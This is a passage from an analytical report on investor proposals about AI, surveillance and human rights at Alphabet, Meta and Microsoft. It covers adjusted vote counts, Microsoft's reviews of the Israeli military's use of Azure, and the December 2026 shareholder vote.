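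If the holders of Class B shares cast all of those votes, and cast them all against the proposal, everyone else cast 2,138.6 million votes against it. Support among everyone else was then 1,783.6 ÷ (1,783.6 + 2,138.6), or 45.5 per cent, ignoring abstentions. If either assumption is wrong, the true figure is lower.

It seems safe to assume that Class B holders cast all their votes. At the same meeting, shareholders cast 8,668.3 million votes against the proposal for one vote per share, only slightly more than the Class B total, and outside shareholders had little reason to oppose it.

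SHARE reports 48.1 per cent support among Class A shareholders in 2024, but this is not comparable with the 2025 figure and so does not show that opinion hardly moved. SHARE's figure implies that it removed only about 7.75 billion votes, so it seems to have counted some Class B holders as outsiders. The table applies each method to all three years.

| Year | Recorded support | SHARE's method | All Class B votes removed |
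|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.0% | 47.3% | about 56% |
| 2024 | 18.6% | 48.1% | about 58% |
| 2025 | 14.3% | about 38% | 45.5% |

The 2025 figure in the third column assumes that SHARE would have removed the same number of votes as in 2024. The last column uses the 2025 count of Class B shares for every year, which probably makes the earlier figures slightly too low. Outside support fell by at least ten percentage points in 2025 by either method, but whether it was ever a majority depends on the method.

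### Misinformation from generative AI

Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, led a second campaign, on false information created or spread with generative AI. Its proposal at Microsoft won 21 per cent of the vote in December 2023, according to ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go "Beyond Platitudes"*. In 2024 Arjuna made the same request at Meta and Alphabet, with Open MIC and the campaign group Ekō.

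The filers wanted an annual report on the risks to the company and to public welfare, what the company would do about them, and how it would measure success. They asked for more than the advertising proposal did, because their request covered action and tracking as well as assessment. Support was about 17 per cent at Meta and 17.6 per cent at Alphabet. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) puts support among independent shareholders at 56.3 per cent at Meta and 45.7 per cent at Alphabet.

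Both boards had recommended voting against the proposals. Julia Cedarholm of Arjuna complained to ESG Investor that technology companies had offered only "platitudes" about ethical AI, and said investors wanted numbers showing how well the companies prevented misinformation.

Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after its vote, but the vote cannot have prompted it because Microsoft had promised the report in July 2023 as one of its voluntary commitments to the White House. Alphabet already published a similar report each year and had reached its sixth by February 2025. These general accounts of policies and controls are useful, but they do not provide the measurement that Arjuna requested.

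The subject returned to Alphabet's ballot in 2026, when Vancity Investment Management asked for an outside assessment of what more the company could do. Support was 9.3 per cent. Excluding all Class B votes, it was 28.6 per cent, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company. The same calculation gives about 54 per cent for the 2024 proposal.

### Military customers and the board's duties

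Alphabet's investors have shown much less interest in what its customers do. In 2025 filers asked for an independent report on how Alphabet checks whether customers who use its technology for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contribute to harm in conflict areas. The proposal won 4.50 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*. Excluding all Class B votes raises its support to only about 14 per cent, so founder control does not explain the defeat.

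The Alphabet board replied that the company's human rights programme ensures it meets its commitment to the UNGPs. The board also pointed to Alphabet's reports on government requests for user data and content removal. Those reports are valuable, but they don't cover how armies use Google's cloud.

The board also cited Google's AI Principles. Less than three months earlier, Google had removed the principles' promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

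Because the vote missed the 5 per cent resubmission threshold, Alphabet can exclude similar proposals for three years. In 2026 Zevin Asset Management raised the issue differently, asking about the business risks of weak controls over user and customer data. The proposal, published by ICCR (2026), cites Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract. It won 6.0 per cent of the vote, or an estimated 18.5 per cent without Class B votes.

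In its 2026 proposal, SHARE asked Alphabet's board to give the audit committee formal responsibility for AI and its risks to human rights. In 2025 the board had cited the committee's oversight of human rights as a reason to reject the advertising assessment. That October, Alphabet removed civil and human rights from the committee's charter, according to the filers' statement in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment*.

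The proposal won 3.7 per cent of the vote, or an estimated 11.5 per cent without Class B votes. Glass Lewis suggests that investors hesitate to overrule a board on its own organisation and may worry about overloading audit committees. Alphabet could also point to the risk and compliance committee it created in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits SHARE's proposal with prompting this change. That seems wrong, because Alphabet had agreed to set up such a committee months earlier, when it settled a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust compliance.

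A narrower request might have won more support. The filers had good evidence that the board had dropped a duty it had recently boasted of, but they asked for a broad new mandate over AI instead of asking the board to restore the old wording.

### Why average support fell

AI proposals at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta won an average of 21.4 per cent of the vote in 2024, 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. These averages are a poor measure of support for human rights requests because they cover all AI proposals, including some on data centres and climate. They also depend on which companies receive the proposals, since the same level of outside support produces a much higher recorded vote at Amazon than at Alphabet or Meta.

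Conservative groups also filed proposals. In 2025 Inspire Investing asked Alphabet to report on AI bias against religious or political views, a proposal that received 0.46 per cent support, according to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*. Average support for the three AI proposals at Alphabet fell from 14.5 per cent in 2024 to 9.0 per cent in 2025. Without Inspire's proposal, the 2025 average would have been 13.3 per cent.

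Investors did not vote against proposals simply because conservatives filed them. The National Legal and Policy Center asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of improperly using outside data to build AI, and in 2026 this had more outside support than any other AI proposal at the three companies. Its 2025 supporting statement for Alphabet focused on privacy lawsuits and regulators, and many progressive investors could have signed it. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) advised Alphabet investors to support this proposal and the advertising assessment but to oppose the Inspire and conflict-area proposals.

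Tracking the same proposal from one year to the next removes the effect of the mix.

| Proposal | Company | First vote | Next vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising assessment | Alphabet | 18.6% (2024) | 14.3% (2025) |
| Use of outside data | Alphabet | 12.4% (2025) | 12.3% (2026) |
| Use of outside data | Meta | 9.9% (2025) | 10.2% (2026) |
| Data centres and climate targets | Amazon | 20.1% (2025) | 18.4% (2026) |

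Most of the fall in support from 2025 to 2026 therefore seems to come from investors filing different proposals. The least popular new one, for a worker-oriented AI council at Amazon, won 0.001 per cent of the vote. The earlier fall came partly from a change of opinion, because the advertising proposal lost almost a quarter of its votes in a year.

The largest asset managers' retreat from environmental and social proposals helps explain why support was already modest by 2024, but it cannot explain much of what happened next. BlackRock backed 47 per cent of such proposals in the year to June 2021 and only 4 per cent in the year to June 2024. Vanguard backed none of the roughly 400 it considered at US companies in the 2024 season, so its support could not fall any further.

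Support for the advertising proposal fell by 559 million votes. BlackRock may have changed its vote, but it held about 2.5 per cent of Alphabet's voting power in 2026, or some 350 million votes, so other investors must have changed theirs too. Glass Lewis still recommended voting for the proposal in 2025, so its advice did not cause the fall.

Proposals for impact assessments can still win support from outside investors. In 2026 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace filed one at Palantir, a data analysis company that works for armed forces and immigration authorities. In a statement from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, Sister Susan Francois, one of the congregation's leaders, says 56 per cent of non-insider investors supported it. That figure is the filers' own count, not Palantir's, and it depends heavily on whom they treated as insiders, because Palantir's founders also hold special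 voting shares.

### Whether losing proposals change companies

The founders of Alphabet and Meta can defeat any shareholder proposal, so filing one there makes sense only if companies sometimes respond to proposals that lose. Research on whether they do is mixed.

*Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues* (Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon, 2016) covers 2,665 environmental, social and governance proposals. Hardly any won a majority, but companies' ratings on the issue concerned tended to improve afterwards. The proposals may not have caused the improvement, since filers choose their targets and some of those companies may have been about to change anyway. Ratings also tend to rise when a company issues new policies and disclosures, which it can do without treating anyone better.

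David, Bloom and Hillman (2007) found the opposite in *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance*. In US data from 1992 to 1998, proposals were associated with worse social performance later. The researchers suspected that managers had resisted investors with money that could have gone towards improvements. Managers were also more willing to settle with powerful shareholders, which puts small religious orders at a disadvantage.

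No shareholder proposal at Alphabet or Meta comes close to passing. Researchers therefore can't use the cleanest method of measuring a proposal's effect, which compares companies where one barely passed with companies where one barely failed.

There is better evidence that private talks can work. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses one large investor's records of 2,152 attempts to influence 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor judged 18 per cent successful. Share prices did about 7 per cent better than expected in the year after a successful attempt began, and no better than expected after a failed one. A church pension plan that Alphabet will not meet is in a much weaker position than this investor, which often approached companies that were willing to listen.

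## Microsoft: government and military use of cloud and AI services

Microsoft has been more willing than Alphabet to negotiate with small investors. In June 2021 the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic congregation, filed a proposal about the technology Microsoft sells to government agencies. That October the company agreed to pay for an independent human rights impact assessment, and the congregation withdrew the proposal before it went to a vote.

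### The 2021 bargain

The sisters had wanted an independent report on how well Microsoft applied its human rights policy to its products and government contracts. Open MIC's *Facing Investor Pressure, Microsoft Agrees to Publish Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment* gives their reasons. Microsoft had at least 16 contracts with US immigration and border agencies and worked for the Department of Defense. It had also developed the Domain Awareness System, a network of cameras and number-plate readers, for the New York police. Impact Investors (2021) had also filed a proposal on customers' use of Microsoft technology, but withdrew it in August because it was so similar to another investor's.

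The proposal clearly led to the assessment. A Microsoft spokesman confirmed the plan in Fortune's *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (2021). Foley Hoag, the law firm that carried out the assessment, says in *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) that Microsoft commissioned it because of the shareholders' concerns, and that the shareholders withdrew the proposal once the company had committed to the assessment.

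Microsoft had promised the sisters an assessment covering police, immigration enforcement "and other government contracts", but the assessment dealt only with American police and immigration agencies. Microsoft's executives argued that adding the armed forces would make it too broad. Foley Hoag discussed the decision with about twenty representatives of civil society groups, many of whom were disappointed because the proposal had expressly asked about military contracts. The assessors interviewed more than fifty people, including eleven senior Microsoft executives, and read internal documents, but they did not review any specific contract.

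Foley Hoag found no case in which Microsoft itself caused harm. It compared Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to parts for a bridge or paper for a book, whose supplier is not responsible if a buyer misuses them. The New York police system was harder to judge because Microsoft's consultants had helped tailor it. Foley Hoag concluded that Microsoft would be directly linked to any abuses the system enabled but did not contribute to them, and so had no responsibility to provide a remedy. The firm admitted that the question was close.

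Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* criticizes the assessors for ignoring guidance from B-Tech, a UN project that applies the UNGPs to technology companies. B-Tech asks whether a company's decisions made the harm possible, whether its marketing encouraged the harmful use, and whether it knew or should have known of the risk and did nothing. The omission is a flaw. The guidance might have changed the verdict on a system built to order for a police force, though probably not on generic cloud storage.

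Microsoft published the assessment in June 2023, about six months late, with 23 recommendations. One was to add human rights options to the form employees use to report ethical concerns, and Microsoft announced such a reporting channel in November 2025. Another was to consider assessing its military customers. More than two years later, there was no public confirmation that it had done so, according to *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* (2025), a briefing by the campaign group Ekō, Investor Advocates for Social Justice and two other organisations. The briefing also quotes Foley Hoag's finding that Microsoft had few internal procedures for identifying and escalating human rights risks.

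A separate proposal for an independent report on government customers, including those with defence contracts, won 20.4 per cent of the vote, according to PRI.

### Two reviews of the Israeli military

In early 2025 the *Guardian* and the Associated Press reported that Israel's armed forces had relied on Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to gather more facts. On 15 May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It conceded that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers.

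The sisters and 58 other investors, who together held more than $80 million in Microsoft shares, filed the due diligence proposal on 1 July. They asked for a report on how effectively Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services.

Five weeks later, on 6 August, the *Guardian* published an investigation with two Israeli outlets, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Azure to store roughly 200 million hours of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The unit kept the recordings in a customised, separate area of the platform, in data centres including some in the Netherlands and Ireland, and reportedly used them to help choose military targets. The journalists relied on internal Microsoft documents and eleven sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

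Microsoft announced another review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the *Guardian*'s report, including evidence of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

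Smith credited the *Guardian*, saying that its outside sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. This only partly explains why the May review found nothing, because the later review did not examine the ministry's stored data either. It used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and the company already had such records in the spring. Microsoft could more fairly argue that the spring reviewers did not know where to look until journalists named a unit and a location, but working out where to look is part of due diligence.

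*Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* also questions Covington's independence. The firm has worked for Microsoft for years, and Smith was once a partner at Covington. These ties are a reason for Microsoft to publish more of the work, though Covington did report findings that embarrassed Microsoft.

### The votes of December 2025

Microsoft's board opposed the due diligence proposal. The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025) quotes the board's claim that Microsoft has a "longstanding robust" programme in line with the UNGPs, and its reference to outside evaluations of that programme. The two outside reviews closest to the subject did not support the board's position, because Foley Hoag's had left out the armed forces and the May review had missed the surveillance.

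On 5 November, a month before the vote, Microsoft also announced improvements to its due diligence and a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns about how the company develops and deploys its technology. It made the announcement in its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025), a supplement to the proxy statement, so shareholders were clearly part of the intended audience.

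The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, campaigned against the proposal with JLens, an affiliated investment adviser. ADL (2025) called the proposal politically motivated and aligned with the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions (BDS) movement, which presses companies to cut ties with Israel. It argued that the proposal would stigmatise lawful business and expose Microsoft to financial and legal risk.

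The request does not mention any country, and Microsoft could satisfy it without giving up any Israeli customers. But the supporting statement is mostly about Israel and cites the boycott campaign as a risk to the company. ADL is therefore right that the proposal is closely tied to the wider dispute, though investors cannot judge from this whether Microsoft's checks work.

In a later timeline, ADL dates the filing to 21 October 2025, which would be after Microsoft had disabled the services. That date must be wrong, because Microsoft's proxy statement, which already included the proposal, has the same date, and the deadline for proposals was months earlier.

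Of the two main proxy advisers, Glass Lewis advised a vote against the proposal and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) advised a vote for it. GeekWire calls the ISS endorsement rare for a first-time filing. Glass Lewis (2024) had, however, backed a request at the December 2024 meeting for a report on the risks of developing weapons.

Shareholders voted on 5 December, ten weeks after Microsoft disabled the services. They also voted on a proposal about data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records. PRI's *Report on Data Operations in Human Rights Hotspots at Microsoft Corporation* records the filer's argument that Saudi law gives state agencies wide access to data and that Microsoft had shown no sign of assessing the effect on human rights. The danger here comes from the government of the country where the data is stored, which may not be a customer. The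 table uses the official count from Microsoft (2025).

| Proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Abstained (millions) | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 1,406.7 | 3,712.8 | 64.0 | 27.48% |
| Due diligence | 1,336.9 | 3,738.3 | 108.3 | 26.34% |

No other shareholder proposal at the meeting reached 14 per cent. Because no founder controls Microsoft's votes, these figures are also a reasonable guide to outside investors' views. Among those investors, the due diligence proposal had nearly twice the support of the similar one at Alphabet earlier in 2025, which won about 14 per cent once founders' votes were removed. Microsoft's admission in September probably helped, since its investors no longer had to rely on allegations alone.

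The due diligence proposal drew 44 million more abstentions than the data centre proposal, perhaps because some investors wanted to stay out of a dispute about Israel. Support for the data centre proposal fell from about a third in 2024.

### What Microsoft published in June 2026

Microsoft released a five-page account of Covington's inquiry on 4 June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Covington worked with a technical consultancy and examined only Microsoft's own business data. Nobody involved opened the Israeli ministry's content. The factual findings had not changed since September.

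According to the summary, the ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with Microsoft's terms. Microsoft also notes press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Disabling the services therefore ended Microsoft's part in the storage but may not have ended the surveillance. In the weeks after the attacks of 7 October 2023, Microsoft had given Israel emergency help in rescuing hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

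In their 2026 proposal, the filers claim more than this evidence supports. In IPJC's copy of the text, they write that Microsoft confirmed its cloud was storing mass surveillance data. Microsoft has confirmed only that its business records support elements of the *Guardian*'s report. It could hardly have confirmed what the files contained without opening them, and the filers fault its due diligence for not doing so.

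Microsoft lists five areas for follow-up:

- It is changing the checks it makes before signing contracts related to national security.
- It is reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
- It will periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security, and what should trigger extra due diligence.
- It will give employees more guidance on those policies and on when to raise a question.
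- It is giving employees more ways to report concerns, chiefly the channel it announced in November 2025.

The work on clearances may matter because an employee who owes secrecy to a foreign military may be unable to tell head office what a customer is doing. According to the August 2025 investigation, some of Microsoft's staff in Israel were veterans of Unit 8200 and seemed to understand the project's military purpose.

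The investors refiled their proposal anyway. The table compares their request with what Microsoft published.

| The filers' request | What Microsoft published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How well due diligence prevents misuse | Plans for better checks before contracts and regular policy reviews | Any judgement of how the old checks performed |
| How well it identifies misuse | Covington's main findings and a reporting channel for staff | Why the May 2025 review found nothing |
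| How well it addresses misuse | An account of how Microsoft disabled the services | What happened to the people under surveillance |
| Customers of AI and cloud services generally | Findings about one ministry, with follow-up on national security customers | Findings about any other customer |
| Violations of human rights or the laws of war | A check against Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Whether the stored calls helped to select targets |

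In its summary of findings, Microsoft names the investigators and says what kind of evidence they used and what they did not examine. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* therefore goes too far in saying that the summary gives no insight into the method. But Microsoft does not say whom the investigators interviewed, what period they covered or what questions they were told to answer, and a reader would need all of that to judge the work.

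The group's complaint about deadlines is nearly right. The only date given for the five areas is Microsoft's 2027 financial year, when employee training will cover the reporting channel. The group also objects that Microsoft had announced most of the steps before the 2025 vote.

The investors' strongest point is about remedy, which Microsoft does not mention. Microsoft also never says whether it contributed to the surveillance, and so owes a remedy, or was only linked to it. Foley Hoag's reasoning in 2023 suggests that the question is open. It treated generic storage as a remote connection to harm and tailored systems as a much closer one. If the *Guardian* is right that Unit 8200 had a customised area of Azure and that some Microsoft engineers knew it held raw intelligence, this case looks more like the tailored system for the New York police than like generic storage.

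The new contract checks also leave a gap, because a private firm that signs up online might never count as a national security customer. The Associated Press found that Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs, opened Azure accounts through a self-service portal in 2018. Microsoft closed that portal in 2021 and says it deleted Landasoft's data.

### What moved Microsoft

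Press reporting seems the most likely cause of Microsoft's September 2025 decision. The company had cleared itself in May, but seven weeks after the newspaper's August investigation it reversed course on the same issue and thanked the newspaper. No other pressure on the company fits the timing as well.

Employees mattered too, partly because some seem to have been the journalists' sources. They had raised similar concerns since 2024, and Smith acknowledged how much they cared about the issue when he announced the decision in a message to staff. But in 2025 Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in demonstrations, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Employees who expect to be punished for speaking up are less likely to use a reporting channel.

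Human rights groups also pressed Microsoft to act, but they had been doing so at many technology companies, and we can't isolate their effect.

The role of European law is harder to assess. Storing recordings from mass surveillance in the Netherlands or Ireland may break the European Union's data protection rules, and after the August report the Dutch government said it would ask for further investigation. Microsoft's lawyers presumably noticed, but the company did not give this as a reason for turning off the services. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties did not bring its complaint until December, after the services were off.

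The decision came ten weeks before the shareholders' vote, so the vote cannot have caused it. Shareholders had filed their proposal in July, and Microsoft mentions them among those who raised concerns, but the proposal had no visible result in the five weeks before the *Guardian*'s report. Investors probably had more influence on what followed. They received the November announcement as voting material, and Microsoft published its summary six months after a quarter of the votes had gone against the board. Their influence still had limits, because Smith had already promised in September to share the lessons of the review.

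The 2023 assessment remains the clearest concession shareholders have won from Microsoft on this subject. They withdrew a proposal in exchange for it, and Microsoft set the assessment's scope.

### The vote due on 8 December 2026

The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary lead the 2026 proposal, with 55 co-filers. Together they hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as the previous year's group. That is about 0.01% of the company, so the result depends on large institutions.

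The request is the same as in 2025, but the filers now say more about US immigration enforcement. They cite a February 2026 *Guardian* report that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025. Microsoft says it does not believe ICE uses the service for mass surveillance. Microsoft employees have filed internal ethics reports about the company's work with ICE.

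Microsoft says its due diligence is continuous and already follows the UNGPs. It plans to report progress on the five areas in its annual human rights report. Investors would get regular updates, but management would be describing its own work, and the filers want to know whether that work succeeds.

ADL and JLens again oppose the filers. Both proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, have recommended votes against two Israel-related human rights proposals at the meeting, according to an ADL press release of 5 December carried by Targeted News Service. Glass Lewis gave the same advice in 2025, but ISS has changed its position. ISS may have decided that the June summary and the five follow-up areas were enough for now, though this is a guess.

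Support could well fall below 26 per cent as a result. A fall would be weak evidence that investors are satisfied with Microsoft's answer, because many institutions give weight to ISS's advice.

The size of the vote also affects whether the filers can resubmit the proposal in 2027. Holloway reported that Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights that year. If the current resubmission thresholds still apply and only the 2025 and 2026 votes count, the filers need 15 per cent to be sure they can resubmit. They could need 25 per cent if Microsoft argued that an earlier proposal on government customers concerned the same subject, as Amazon did when it excluded the Baptist group's proposal. The 2025 proposal exceeded 25 per cent by little more than one percentage point.
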